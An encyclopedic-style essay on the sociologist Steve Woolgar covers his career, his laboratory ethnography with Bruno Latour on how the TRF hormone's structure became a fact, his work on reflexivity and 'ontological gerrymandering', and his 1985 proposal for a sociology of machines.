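# Steve Woolgar, sociologist of science and technology: his career and his work on machines

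## From engineering at Cambridge to chairs at Brunel, Oxford and Linköping

Steve Woolgar (born 1950) is a British sociologist of science and technology. He trained as an engineer at Cambridge, turned to sociology for his doctorate, and later became a professor at Brunel University, at Oxford and at Linköping University in Sweden. His best-known book is *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of daily work in a Californian research laboratory, written with the French scholar Bruno Latour. In 1985 he published a paper arguing that research on artificial intelligence gives sociologists a reason to re-examine their assumption that only human behaviour is social. Much of his later work concerns computers and the people who design and use them.

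His field is now called science and technology studies (STS), a name hardly anyone used when he started. Its members study science and technology as social practices, meaning work that people do together in particular places with particular equipment and habits.

### Cambridge and York

The story of Woolgar's early years comes largely from his own memory. He told it at Oxford, some forty years after the events, in a conversation with the social scientist Koichi Mikami, which the two published as *STS as a Program of Ontological Disobedience* (2018). Saïd Business School's profile, *Steve Woolgar*, confirms his main posts and his Cambridge degrees (a first in the BA, then an MA and a PhD). His own account is the only source for his motives and for most of the encounters.

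By that account, engineering bored him. Students had to learn a great many facts and got little encouragement to think about them, and at one point he considered switching to medicine. Then he found that the engineering degree had a "management option", which combined statistics and mathematics with industrial relations and the sociology of work and organisations, but had little to do with management. Woolgar took it in his final year, more or less by default, and enjoyed it. One of the teachers was the sociologist Michael Mulkay.

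The group asked him to stay for a doctorate, hoping he would connect its management and sociology sides. Within a few months he had decided he only wanted to do sociology, and he began a thesis under Mulkay on the discovery of pulsars and the research field that grew up around them. Pulsars are the dense, spinning remains of stars, which radio telescopes pick up as very regular pulses. Cambridge radio astronomers had detected the first one in 1967, so the scientists he needed to interview worked in the same town. A researcher from Manchester had the same idea and started interviewing all the radio astronomers, which annoyed Mulkay.

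After a year Mulkay grew tired of Cambridge, took a job in the sociology department at York and suggested that Woolgar join him at what he called "a real university". Woolgar went, though he stayed registered at Cambridge. Nigel Gilbert, Mulkay's first doctoral student in the sociology of science, moved to York at the same time, and Woolgar's contemporaries in the lively group there included Andrew Webster and Jonathan Potter. Woolgar later started a Discourse and Reflexivity Group at York with Malcolm Ashmore, another of Mulkay's students. Its meetings led to *Knowledge and Reflexivity* (1988), a collection that Woolgar edited.

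### The field in the 1970s

Robert Merton dominated the sociology of science in the United States. He studied science as an institution, focusing on its norms, its rewards and the relations between scientists. On this view, scientists' conclusions about nature were mostly outside the scope of sociology.

The British groups thought it was. At Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, Barry Barnes and David Bloor developed the "strong programme". Bloor set out its rules in 1976. A sociologist should look for the causes of scientific beliefs, be impartial between true and false ones, explain both by the same kinds of cause, and accept that the same treatment applies to sociology. Woolgar later gave the last rule far more weight than Bloor did. Harry Collins, working almost alone at Bath, studied physicists who were trying to build a new type of laser. None managed it from written instructions; they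 needed contact with somebody who had already made one work.

Collins promoted the label "sociology of scientific knowledge", or SSK, for research of this kind. SSK is the study of how social processes shape the content of scientific knowledge, not only the institutions of science. Sociologists chose to study scientific knowledge partly for strategic reasons. It looked like the hardest possible case, so if they could show that it was a social product, they could assume the same of softer kinds of knowledge.

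Many philosophers thought this was nonsense. Woolgar remembers a meeting in Oxford at which the social theorist Steven Lukes asked Bloor whether he would change his argument for enough money, since sociologists apparently held that it was all a question of resources. The jibe has some force against the view that interests alone settle what scientists believe, but much less against the strong programme, which looks for causes of belief without requiring them to be financial. Woolgar thought the philosophers were oversimplifying the position in order to dismiss it.

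Woolgar belonged to neither Edinburgh nor Bath, and he drew on ethnomethodology, which mattered less to both. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel founded ethnomethodology, the study of the everyday methods by which people make their actions orderly and intelligible to one another. When a scientist explains how a discovery came about, an ethnomethodologist asks how the scientist puts the explanation together and what it does in the conversation, rather than starting with whether it is correct. At York Woolgar shared a house for a year with Paul Drew, a strict practitioner of conversation analysis, the branch of ethnomethodology that closely examines recorded talk. In 1976 Woolgar took a paper on "scientists' accounts", meaning explanations of this kind, to the first meeting of the Society for Social Studies of Science, at Cornell. The organisers thought "accounts" meant bookkeeping and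 put him on a panel about the economics of science.

### Brunel

Brunel hired him as a lecturer in sociology in 1975. The department liked the idea of offering some sociology of science, but it mainly wanted someone who could teach across sociology. It also had him teach statistics because he had been an engineer. He met Latour at a conference in Berkeley in 1976 and finished the pulsar thesis in 1978. *Laboratory Life* came out in 1979.

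Woolgar had no group around him at Brunel until the 1990s, when he had become senior enough to influence appointments and push for candidates who would teach general sociology and also specialise in science and technology. Michael Lynch, an American ethnomethodologist who had done his own study of laboratory work under Garfinkel, came for six or seven years. Alan Irwin, Andrew Barry and Ros Gill also joined. Woolgar became professor of sociology and head of department.

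Brunel also had a research centre, the Centre for Research into Innovation, Culture and Technology (CRICT), which brought in fellows and students. It is not entirely clear who founded it. The note on Woolgar that accompanies the 2018 interview calls him its founder and director, while his Oxford profile calls him only its director. The Independent's obituary of the media sociologist Roger Silverstone lists Silverstone as CRICT's director from 1987 to 1991. According to *Professor Roger Silverstone*, a tribute from IAMCR, the international association of media researchers, his ideas won the backing of the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science. The council funded six such centres under a ten-year programme on information and communication technologies. Probably Silverstone ran the centre first and Woolgar took over in the 1990s.

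Running CRICT meant raising money, and Woolgar tells a story about his own misjudgment in doing so. When visitors with research funds were coming from London, he told his colleagues to wear suits, prepare snappy slides and stick to facts rather than clever theory. The presentation went badly. Eventually one visitor asked whether Woolgar and his colleagues hadn't heard of postmodernism. The visitors had wanted some French theory to take back to their workplace. Woolgar concluded that social scientists carry untested assumptions about what managers and officials are like.

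He also joined the national panel that graded sociology departments. From the 1980s the British government ran periodic research assessment exercises, in which panels of academics rated the research of every department in their subject. Departments' money and reputation depended on the results. Woolgar says openly that he took part because a seat on the panel was a good way to help improve Brunel's rating. John Urry, who headed the panel, had decided that sociology needed an expert on science, and Woolgar served twice. He regards the invitation as the point at which the sociological establishment accepted that it needed people from STS. He is not a neutral judge of that, but his view is plausible, because a discipline doesn't usually let specialists in a fringe area help grade its departments.

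In the late 1990s he directed the ESRC's "Virtual Society?" programme on the social effects of new electronic technologies. Oxford approached him as the programme was coming to an end.

### A professor of marketing

Anthony Hopwood, dean of Oxford's new Saïd Business School, approached Woolgar. Business schools are usually divided into finance, marketing, operations and so on. Hopwood wanted to organise teaching around intellectual themes that cut across these divisions, and he thought the way to do it was to appoint people who had no obvious place in a business school. When Woolgar heard that the post was a chair of marketing, he replied that Hopwood had the wrong man. Hopwood explained that the donor wanted the word "marketing" in the title, but that Woolgar would not have to teach or research marketing. He said the school wanted Woolgar to develop STS, and that he could probably drop the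 title after a year or so.

Woolgar moved to Oxford in 2000 and kept the title. Some reference entries call the post a chair of sociology and marketing, but according to the business school he joined as Professor of Marketing, and his Green Templeton College page, *Professor Steve Woolgar*, lists him as Emeritus Professor of Marketing.

He kept the title of professor of marketing because it was useful, giving access that an STS scholar with a sociology title would often have had to argue for. It helped his student Elena Simakova get into a company's marketing department to observe it, and it helped his own research with Tanja Schneider on neuromarketing, the use of brain science to study consumers. Someone once telephoned to ask whether he could help rebrand Bulgaria. From 2006 he advised World Brand Lab, a consultancy that values brands, and he jokes that he has a parallel life as a "brand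 guru" in China.

Inside the school, STS became one of the units for organising teaching and research, alongside finance, marketing and organisational behaviour. Woolgar says that colleagues in other business schools envied this. He never taught on the MBA, which he half regrets, and put his time into research and doctoral students. His group ran a conference each summer. The title of the first, "Does STS Mean Business?", could be read as asking whether STS is any use to business or whether STS was now getting serious. In its profile of him, The Conversation describes the subject as what happens to STS when it moves into management schools. The group held two meetings under that title, and journal publications followed, though Woolgar thinks that they attracted less notice than they deserved. A later conference, on the "turn to ontology", did better and led to a special issue of *Social Studies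 of Science* in 2013. STS lost its special position in the school, Woolgar says, after Hopwood retired as dean.

### Two kinds of disobedience

In 2005 Woolgar contributed an autobiographical essay to *The Disobedient Generation*, a volume in which sociologists shaped by the 1960s looked back on their careers. Mikami discusses the essay in a commentary on the interview. In it, Woolgar distinguishes two kinds of disobedience. Instrumental disobedience means challenging an orthodoxy on behalf of an alternative, and it stops once the alternative has become the new orthodoxy. Ontological disobedience is "a form of constant revolution" that keeps unsettling whatever people take for granted, with no particular end in view. Woolgar prefers the second kind. He thought that the strong programme had been daring at first but had become a fairly stable system of explanation.

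Woolgar sat on the grading panel, ran a department and advised brand consultants, which does not look much like the career of a permanent revolutionary. Mikami argues that he needed these roles because people ignore criticism from someone wholly outside. On this account, Woolgar made himself an insider with an odd title and criticised from there, rather as an anthropologist joins in village life while remaining a stranger. This fits Woolgar's complaint elsewhere in the interview that critics of marketing denounce the trade from a distance and persuade nobody in it.

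A second difficulty, which is harder to answer, is that constant unsettling can itself become a routine. In 1993 the sociologist Trevor Pinch, replying to one of Woolgar's attacks, called this routine "the Woolgar Formula". The label was pointed because Woolgar regularly complained that his colleagues took a formula that had worked on one subject and applied it to the next.

### Prizes and Linköping

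In 2008 the Society for Social Studies of Science gave Woolgar its John Desmond Bernal Prize for distinguished contribution to the field. Mulkay had received it in 1986 and Latour in 1992. Mikami, recalling the prize lecture, admits that at the time he partly shared some Japanese colleagues' view that Woolgar's work was too philosophical and impractical. The Academy of Social Sciences elected Woolgar in 2010.

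His last chair was at Linköping, in the department of Technology and Social Change, where he had already been a visiting professor. He took it up at about the start of 2014. The best evidence for this date is the Swedish Research Council's *Implementation of the grant for international recruitment of leading researchers* (2021), an evaluation by an international panel, according to which the university appointed him for seven years on a contract due to finish at the end of 2020. The research group's page, Linköping University's *Values*, also gives 2014 as the year of the grant that paid for the recruitment. The grant was about 40 million Swedish kronor, near the bottom of the scheme's range of 36 to 150 million. He worked half-time in Sweden for the first two years and full-time by the time of the evaluation.

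The panel called his recruitment "quite a coup" for the university and praised the group's theoretical work, but it found the lasting benefit hard to see. Woolgar had hired doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers but no one in mid-career, because none of the applicants suited his plans for the group. That left no obvious successor and no plan for funding the work after he retired. He saw himself as the "fulcrum" of the group and expected his influence to spread as its members took jobs elsewhere. The panel also blamed the university for asking so little of him in terms of milestones or a succession plan. It was asked to judge how universities had used the money and did not assess the quality of the research. The outcome is roughly what one would expect, given that Woolgar distrusted settled schools of thought and did not want to found one.

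His colleagues were warmer, and planned a farewell conference, "Provocation: STS after Woolgar", for December 2020. They postponed it because of the pandemic and held it in Norrköping on 19 and 20 August 2021, with half of the participants online. The speakers included Annemarie Mol of Amsterdam and his old Brunel colleague Michael Lynch. Jelmer Brüggemann, the head of the division, credited Woolgar with having "really broadened the network" of its researchers (Linköping University, 2021). Woolgar is now emeritus at both Oxford and Linköping. He continued to publish after the farewell, including Latour's obituary for *Nature* in 2022.

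## Laboratory Life and how a statement becomes a fact

Woolgar's first publication criticised the use of statistics to study science, arguing that scholars took the numbers at face value and did not ask what they measured. It earned him an invitation to an August 1976 conference in Berkeley on quantitative methods in the history of science, where Merton chaired his session and Latour was also present. According to Woolgar in Mikami and Woolgar, he and Latour felt out of place among the quantitative historians and spent a long time talking.

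Latour then invited Woolgar to the Salk Institute near San Diego, where Latour was observing the laboratory of Roger Guillemin, a physiologist who studied brain hormones. Woolgar remembers Latour picking up a pipette, remarking that "with this, they imagine they can measure the quantity of liquid", and putting it down very carefully. Sociologists had interviewed scientists and read their papers, but as far as Woolgar knew, nobody had sat in a laboratory and looked at it with such detachment. He and Latour agreed to work on the material together.

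Latour and Woolgar trace this approach to Latour's earlier research in the Ivory Coast in a postscript to the second edition of *Laboratory Life* (1979). White teachers in technical schools there complained that African boys could not "see in three dimensions". Latour found that the schools taught engineering drawing before any practical work, to boys who mostly came from rural areas and had never handled an engine. He began to distrust explanations based on how other people's minds work, and wondered what would happen if he studied first-rate scientists with the methods he had used on Ivorian farmers. Guillemin, who like Latour came from Burgundy, gave him an office, full access to the archives and a part-time job as a technician. Latour stayed from October 1975 to August 1977.

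Woolgar describes the division of labour as "his fieldwork but my writing". Latour's English was still poor and he knew little of the sociology of science beyond Merton, so Woolgar supplied the knowledge of the literature as well as most of the prose. Latour agrees on the main point in Mazanderani and Latour's *The Whole World is Becoming Science Studies* (2018), where he dates the meeting to the same August and says he learned through Woolgar that the British schools existed, and only then started to read them.

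The ideas came from both men, however. The opening chapter uses Woolgar's material on pulsars, and the book's central analysis, of scientific statements, builds on a paper Latour wrote in 1976 and on continental semiotics, the theory of signs.

### A tribe that writes

Latour and Woolgar invent a character called "the observer" to keep their distance from the scientists' own explanations. He knows what walls and coats are for but has never seen a laboratory. His first guesses are silly; for example, he wonders whether the scientists tell the future from the entrails of rats.

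The observer in Laboratory Life notices how much the laboratory's staff write. Technicians number hundreds of tubes, pencil figures on the fur of rats and fill large bound books with what they have just done. In one procedure two women inject rats, draw off samples and put them in tubes. After a week of careful handling the samples go into a machine, which prints a sheet of figures, and the staff throw the tubes away. At each step they lose interest in what came before. A computer turns the figures into a data sheet, a technician turns the data sheet into a curve on graph paper, and the curve ends up in an article.

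*Laboratory Life* calls the written traces "inscriptions". An "inscription device" is any piece or arrangement of equipment that turns a material substance into a figure or diagram that the scientists in the offices can use directly in an argument. A centrifuge doesn't qualify, because it only changes matter from one state to another. A hormone test does, even if it occupies five people and several rooms for three weeks. Once the test has produced a curve, scientists discuss the curve as though it came straight from the substance, and they no longer mention the work in between.

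Laboratory workers need labels and notebooks to tell one sample from another. Latour, an incompetent technician, was adding doses to beakers when he lost track of whether he had already filled beaker 12. He guessed, and ruined a day's work.

The observer concludes that the laboratory is a factory for papers, and calculates that each paper cost about $60,000 in 1975 and $30,000 in 1976. This description angered the scientists, who said that the point was what the papers were about. Their complaint is reasonable, and the rest of the book is in effect a reply to it.

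### Five types of statement

Latour and Woolgar start from the wording of scientific papers. Scientists attach remarks such as "it was reported that" or "it is unlikely that" to their assertions. Latour and Woolgar call such a remark a modality, meaning a statement about another statement, and they sort statements into five types according to their modalities.

| Type | Kind of statement | Example from the book |
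|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conjecture, usually at the end of a paper or in private talk | Somebody in Colorado claims to have a precursor of a hormone |
| 2 | A claim with remarks on how much evidence there is for it | A certain chemical change is unlikely, but there is little evidence on the point |
| 3 | An assertion with a lighter qualification, often a reference to whoever showed it | Oxytocin is generally assumed to come from certain nerve cells |
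| 4 | An explicit assertion that nobody disputes, typical of textbooks | Ribosomal proteins begin to bind to pre-RNA soon after transcription starts |
| 5 | Something so familiar that people state it only to newcomers | A rat on neuroleptic drugs stays where it is on an upright wire mesh |

Scientists try to move their own statements down this table and sometimes push other people's back up. In one exchange, a researcher describes a test, and a colleague objects that the test may just be measuring melatonin, which blocks the hormone in question. The objection turns an unstated assumption into a doubtful claim. The researcher replies that he doesn't believe the melatonin data, which casts doubt on his colleague's premise in turn.

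Latour and Woolgar admit that the scale is cruder than it looks. Depending on the context, a reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody had to establish it, or strengthen one that would otherwise seem unsupported. A statement's wording is therefore only a clue to its standing.

### The case of TRF

The longest example is TRF, thyrotropin-releasing factor. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, sends this hormone to the pituitary gland, which releases thyrotropin, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. By 1962 researchers agreed that the brain somehow controlled thyrotropin, but the idea that it did so through a separate substance was a conjecture, in a field one reviewer described as "littered with dead and dying hypotheses".

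Guillemin decided to determine the chemical structure, whatever it took. In 1963 he published a review with fourteen criteria that a new releasing factor would have to meet before anyone should accept that it existed. Most of the earlier literature failed them. A Japanese researcher, Schibuzawa, had already announced that he had isolated TRF and had given its composition, but other laboratories found no activity in his samples, and he published nothing new on it after 1962. Schreiber, in Czechoslovakia, dropped out because he couldn't get enough animal brains or the radioactive iodine for the tests. A chemist working in England gave up when he saw how much the Americans were spending.

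Latour and Woolgar stress that the new standard priced competitors out, and it plainly did. But Guillemin also had a scientific reason for it. The field was full of artefacts, effects produced by the procedure rather than by any hormone, and a good test had to exclude them.

The remaining rival was Andrew Schally, who had once worked in Guillemin's laboratory. Schally used pig brains, while Guillemin used sheep brains. Both assumed that TRF was a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. But in 1966, enzymes that should have broken up a peptide left Guillemin's samples as active as before, and his group suggested that TRF might not be a simple peptide.

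Schally's results that year suggested otherwise. He found three amino acids (histidine, glutamic acid and proline) in equal proportions, but they made up only 30% of the weight of his sample. He trusted Guillemin's suggestion over his own data. He then tested synthetic compounds with the three amino acids in every possible order, found that none was active, and concluded that the missing 70% was essential. Guillemin did not believe Schally's analysis. Neither group followed up the answer, although it was more or less in print.

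By the end of 1968, the National Institutes of Health wanted to know what its funding had produced. It called the researchers to a meeting in Tucson in January 1969, with their funding under threat. There Guillemin's chemist, Roger Burgus, reported the same three amino acids in equal proportions, this time making up 80% of the weight. This meant that TRF was probably a peptide after all, and it reduced the number of possible structures to twenty or thirty.

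The rest went quickly:

- Burgus tested the six possible orders of the three amino acids and, like Schally, found them all inactive. This time he concluded that one end of the chain needed a chemical change. After the change one order was active, and only one.
- He then compared synthetic versions with the natural hormone. In July 1969 his group still thought that the differences were too large, and rejected the structure that turned out to be right.
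- Schally's group, in a paper submitted on 22 September, declared the natural and synthetic substances identical. Burgus thought their evidence, from a method called thin-layer chromatography, fell short of proof.
- Also in September, Burgus found a way to get the natural hormone into a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by the masses of their fragments. Nobody in the field could see a significant difference between its spectrum and that of the synthetic version.

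From then on researchers said that TRF *is* Pyro-Glu-His-Pro-NH2, not that it was "like" the synthetic compound. Latour and Woolgar do not number the stages, but they are easy to identify. A conjecture about some substance became a claim hedged with evidence, then something "Guillemin and Schally have established", and then a plain sentence in a textbook. Finally it became a white powder that laboratories could order from a chemical company and mention only under "materials and methods". Between 1962 and 1970 fewer than 25 people published 64 papers on isolating the hormone. By 1975, 698 articles had its name in the title, most of them by people who only wanted to use it.

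The mass spectrometer ended the argument because its results were so hard to dispute. Any chemist could find fault with a chromatograph, but to reject the spectrum a critic would have had to challenge a good deal of physics. Latour and Woolgar generalise from this that what people call reality is "the set of statements considered too costly to modify".

### Did the dispute make the molecule?

The obvious objection is that this account confuses how people came to believe something with whether it is true. Burgus's funding, Schally's deference to Guillemin and the price of sheep brains explain why scientists accepted the structure in 1969 and not in 1966, but not why the molecule has that structure. Latour and Woolgar's example of a realist is the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, who held that metals would still conduct electricity in a world without scientists.

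Latour and Woolgar answer that realists get the order of events wrong. During a dispute, scientists have only statements. When it settles, the statement splits into a thing and a sentence about the thing, and people then treat the thing as the reason for the sentence. On this view, reality is the outcome of the settlement, so nobody can use it to explain the settlement. Latour and Woolgar also argue that Bhaskar can describe the objects he takes to exist independently of science only by repeating what scientists say about them. If someone points out that the hormone also works in hospitals, they reply that this is unsurprising, because a hospital can show it only by setting up the same laboratory test.

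Latour and Woolgar insist they are not denying that facts exist, and they call the argument a "methodological precaution". As a precaution, it is sound. Nobody in 1966 could appeal to the structure of TRF, because nobody knew it, and a historian who says Guillemin won because he was right leaves out what needs explaining.

Latour and Woolgar also make a stronger claim, which does not follow. A doctor can't cite a diagnosis before making it, but the disease may already be causing the fever. In the same way, the structure of TRF could affect what happened in the test tubes before anyone could cite it. The researchers chose which six modified compounds to test and how to read the results, but they did not choose for one to work and five to fail. Burgus had not expected such a simple molecule. Two rival groups, working on different animals and with good reason to contradict each other, arrived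 at the same structure. These results are hard to explain unless the molecule itself helped produce them.

The wording of *Laboratory Life* gives the realist some support. Latour and Woolgar write that if Schally had not believed Guillemin, he "would have found the structure of TRF(H) in 1966". This makes sense only if the structure already existed then, three years before the question was settled. They concede elsewhere that they struggled to avoid the language of discovery and blame habits of speech, but habit probably doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

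They could reply that all this relies on hindsight, and that TRF "might yet turn out to be an artefact". That was possible in 1979, because nobody had yet managed to measure it in the body. But the possibility shows only that a scientific explanation can be wrong, which realists accept, and not that the explanation is circular.

### Reception

Woolgar remembers the first reviews as ungenerous. For a couple of years, he and Latour reassured each other at conferences that there was a lot of good stuff in the book. He recalls one reviewer complaining of "a really bumpy ride over a rough terrain". He is almost certainly misremembering Ron Westrum's 1982 review, which the postscript quotes as saying "an extremely bumpy ride over fascinating terrain".

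According to Woolgar, another review said that he and Latour had unwittingly proved everything philosophers had claimed about laboratories. This seems to be Tilley's 1981 review, which called the book "a striking corroboration" of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances when scientists try to refute its theories. The scientists in the book attacked one another's claims, just as Popper had described. Latour and Woolgar conceded that they had studied the laboratory too much in isolation from society, and that nothing in the text could stop a reader from drawing the opposite conclusion to theirs. John Stewart, a Marxist critic, objected that they ignored class and exploitation.

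Jonas Salk, who developed the first polio vaccine and founded the institute, wrote the book's introduction. He praised the book for avoiding gossip and recommended that other laboratories take in a philosopher or sociologist. He also called its tools "crude and qualitative" and had doubts about its main thesis, since in his own work he found "many details which do not fit this picture". He did not list any, though few people were better placed to. Guillemin's staff thought the finished book unsurprising, if not trivial, and preferred a journalist's account of the race with Schally.

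The first edition had the subtitle *The Social Construction of Scientific Facts*. In 1986 Latour and Woolgar dropped "social". They explained that the word had meant something only when sociologists used it to contrast the social side of science with its technical content. If everything in a laboratory is social, down to the mark of a pen on graph paper, the word tells the reader nothing. They added that they had been using it ironically all along. It is hard to believe that this was true of both of them, since they wrote flatly in the first edition that "TRF is a thoroughly social construction" and offered the case in support of Bloor's strong programme. It is easier to believe of Latour, who says in Mazanderani and Latour that he never believed in social explanation "for a minute". The change also makes the thesis milder, since most of Guillemin's staff would have said themselves that facts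 take a great deal of construction.

In Mikami and Woolgar, Woolgar attributes the eventual success of *Laboratory Life* to its method, because nobody had published a study of what scientists do all day. He acknowledges that others were close behind, among them Karin Knorr Cetina in Berkeley and Sharon Traweek, who studied particle physicists at Stanford. He calls the collaboration with Latour delightful and describes him as "strange, amazing, inventive".

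Latour and Woolgar ended the original draft of *Laboratory Life* with a sentence calling their own analysis "ultimately unconvincing" and asking readers not to take it seriously, on the ground that a sociologist's account is as much a construction as a chemist's. The publisher cut the sentence from the 1979 edition, saying that the firm was not in the habit of publishing anything that "proclaimed its own worthlessness".

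## From doubting sociology's own categories to a sociology of machines

The sentence that the publisher cut from *Laboratory Life* raised the problem of reflexivity, which Woolgar worked on for the next decade. Reflexivity means asking the same questions about one's own research that one asks about other people's knowledge. Bloor had made it a rule of the strong programme, but in practice this meant little more than that someone could one day study sociologists too. Woolgar wanted sociologists to question themselves while they were working. By 1985 he was asking why sociologists in general assumed that only people are social.

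### Interests and reflexivity

He began in 1981 with an article on "interests". Followers of the strong programme often explained a scientist's belief by the social interests it served. Donald MacKenzie, for example, traced a quarrel between the statisticians Karl Pearson and George Udny Yule partly to Pearson's commitment to eugenics. Woolgar objected that such explanations treat the scientist's theory as a construction and the interest as a plain fact. But a sociologist has to infer the interest from letters and publications, which a colleague might read differently.

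Woolgar argued that sociologists had chosen what to take as given without saying so. His argument doesn't show that any particular interest explanation is false. Pearson did campaign for eugenics, and every explanation has to take something as given.

His own thesis contained a similar puzzle. The Cambridge astronomers had labelled their first pulsar recordings "LGM", for "little green men". A sociologist might say that pulsars could have turned out to be something else. If this means only that people could have misread the signals, the sociologist is relying on the astronomers' knowledge of what the signals really were. If it means that the object itself would have been different, the claim is much harder to defend. In 1983 Woolgar complained that his colleagues depended on this contrast between how things are and how they seem while claiming to have no opinion about how things are.

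Woolgar published two books in 1988. In *Science: The Very Idea*, a short textbook, he argued that a graph and an ethnographer's notes present the same difficulties when used as evidence. Their meaning changes with the occasion, readers can always ask for further clarification, and readers interpret the evidence for an object using what they already believe about it. Scientists and sociologists both manage these difficulties in practice, but sociologists tend to notice them only in scientists' work.

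In the other book, *Knowledge and Reflexivity*, Woolgar experimented with form by following chapters with short "reflexions" on what their authors had just done. Mulkay contributed a "self-exemplifying text" about Don Quixote's double, and Anna Wynne examined accounts of how people come to be diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. The format is honest, but a reader who wants to know about multiple sclerosis has to read a good deal about writing.

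### Ontological gerrymandering

From 1979 to 1981 Woolgar was a visiting professor at McGill University in Montreal, which asked him to teach an undergraduate course on social problems. British departments did not teach the subject. Publishers sent him free textbooks on crime, drugs and abortion, most of which accepted the usual definition of each problem and went on to discuss solutions. His teaching assistant, a graduate student named Dorothy Pawluch, guided him through the field.

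The regular teacher, Malcolm Spector, was on leave. He and John Kitsuse had argued in 1977 that sociologists should study how people come to define something as a problem. Woolgar saw in this work the same virtues and faults as in his own field, and in February 1985 he and Pawluch published a critique of it.

Gerrymandering is redrawing electoral boundaries so that one's own side wins. In "ontological gerrymandering", the boundary separates the claims a sociologist opens to doubt from those the sociologist leaves alone. Puddephatt (2021), in *The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?*, defines it as treating some people's claims as social constructions while making realist claims about social conditions.

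Marijuana is the standard example. The argument runs like this:

1. Over some years, attitudes to smoking marijuana changed.
2. The nature of marijuana did not change.
3. Therefore the change in attitudes had social causes, and the "marijuana problem" is a construction.

The argument depends on the second step, which is a claim about marijuana itself. The sociologist treats what officials say about the drug as a construction, but expects the reader to accept this claim. People have since disputed it, because growers now produce much stronger cannabis than in the 1970s. If the drug changed, some of the change in attitudes may be a response to that.

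A reader with no sympathy for Woolgar's wider scepticism can still use this criticism as a reminder to check what an explanation holds constant, though Woolgar did not mean it that way. The remedy Puddephatt describes is to treat all parties' claims even-handedly as putative, but Woolgar came to think there was no remedy. Sociologists have to stop doubting somewhere to say anything, so they all gerrymander, and he wanted them to keep noticing where they did it. Scholars had cited the paper more than 900 times by the early 2020s, which surprised him because he had not kept up with the field.

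### The dispute with Collins and Yearley

Woolgar recalls in Mikami and Woolgar that, until about 1990, the new sociologists of science had a common enemy in the philosophers who defended scientific objectivity. He dates the first visible divisions among the sociologists to a 1992 collection, *Science as Practice and Culture*, in which they argued with one another instead.

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley called their contribution "Epistemological Chicken", after the game in which children run across a road in front of traffic and the last to cross wins. They thought their colleagues were similarly competing to be the most radical. Relativists had doubted that nature settles scientific disputes. Woolgar and the reflexivists also doubted the sociologists' own reports, and Latour and Michel Callon gave up the distinction between people and things. Collins and Yearley objected that a sociologist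 who doubts everything equally has no findings to offer, and leaves scientists as the only people entitled to speak about nature.

Collins had a working alternative, which he calls "methodological relativism" in lecture slides headed Cardiff School of Social Sciences. A sociologist studying a dispute in physics treats the physical facts as undecided, because otherwise anyone could end the inquiry by announcing which side was right. This is a rule for doing research and implies nothing about whether the facts are real. The sociologist still treats social life as real, much as a physicist treats matter. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, a philosophical paper, suggests that "sociological foundationalist" describes Collins better than his own label, "empirical relativist".

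In his reply, "Some Remarks about Positionism", Woolgar rejected the idea that everyone in an argument must hold a position and defend it. He saw reflexive questioning as an activity, not as the most extreme in a series of doctrines. He later added that pointing out gerrymandering was never meant to accuse anyone of a mistake, since that would imply that he knew a better way.

The reply deals with the charge of extremism but does less to answer the charge of sterility. Answering that charge requires showing that doubting sociology's own categories turned up something worth studying, and Woolgar's best evidence that it had was already seven years old.

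### "Why not a Sociology of Machines?"

Woolgar published *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* in November 1985, nine months after the paper with Pawluch. It seems natural to infer that the earlier paper helped to produce the later one. In both he looks for what an argument exempts from doubt. Researchers on social problems exempted the condition itself, while sociologists generally exempted the axiom that "there is something distinctively 'social' about human behaviour".

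Woolgar began by surveying how people discussed AI and expert systems. Expert systems, the commercial hope of 1980s AI, were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow set of problems. He found that participants in these discussions took a narrow view of what sociologists were competent to study. They also talked a great deal about progress but disagreed widely about what existing programs could do.

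Such confidence in progress is odd in a field whose present state nobody can agree on. Woolgar traced the oddity to the interpretive flexibility of "intelligence" and "expertise", meaning that people could understand both words in several ways. If a program wins a chess endgame, an enthusiast can say that it has some intelligence because chess requires it, while a sceptic can say that the win shows only that endgames need nothing more than calculation. Both can argue the same way about the next program, whatever it does.

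The discussions also rested on fixed dichotomies, above all the one between humans and machines. Joerges quotes Woolgar at length on who benefits from it in *Images of Technology in Sociology* (1990). According to Woolgar, certain people in AI had become "highly effective salespersons" who claimed a human expertise in speaking for the machines, and everybody else had to defer to them. Sociologists of science had learned not to analyse scientists using scientists' own distinctions, such as the one between the technical and the social. Woolgar argued that they should be equally careful about borrowing the distinction between humans and machines from these salespersons.

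He then went through the ways in which a sociologist might study AI:

- **Study the researchers.** One could describe the AI community as one would any other group of scientists. Woolgar thought this the weaker project, because it would reveal little about what the researchers make.
- **Study machines as social constructions.** One could show how people design, describe and use them. But people then do all the constructing, so the sociologist has accepted the distinction between humans and machines before starting.
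- **Study machines as subjects.** One could apply ordinary sociological methods to the machines themselves. Woolgar saw "no difficulties of principle" here, and thought the idea would seem bizarre only to people unwilling to grant that intelligent machines have human intelligence.
- **Study humans and machines together.** Even treating machines as subjects relies on the old distinction, since it merely moves them to the other side. Woolgar therefore proposed to study a single language community of "expert machines and machine experts".

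The first project would leave sociology as it was, but Woolgar wanted to use AI to re-examine the axiom about human behaviour. He said that sociologists had never had to defend the view that only humans have a social life, and that they now had a reason to try. He did not claim that expert systems had one. He also asked how far the approach could go, and whether one could study a community in which the machines were bicycles, missiles or food processors.

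Joerges, a sociologist in Berlin, admired the ambition but thought the analysis might be "upside down". Woolgar had presented the sharp line between humans and machines as a strategy of the AI community. Joerges pointed out that AI researchers were the people trying hardest to erase that line, and that most of the people Woolgar cited as evidence were not real computer scientists. A sociologist who dropped the distinction would therefore be agreeing with the people promoting AI. Woolgar himself relied on the AI researchers' project when he wrote that their attempts to probe the limits of the distinction would let sociologists study it empirically.

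This is a good objection, and Woolgar's point holds only in part. He had noticed that promoters sharpen the line when explaining why customers need an expert to interpret the product, but he made too little of the fact that they can also blur it when describing the product.

The claim that there were "no difficulties of principle" was also too hasty. A sociologist who interviewed an expert system in 1985 would mostly have received rules that its programmers had obtained from human specialists, and so would have learned about those specialists. The proposal makes more sense for today's language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and give answers that nobody wrote in advance.

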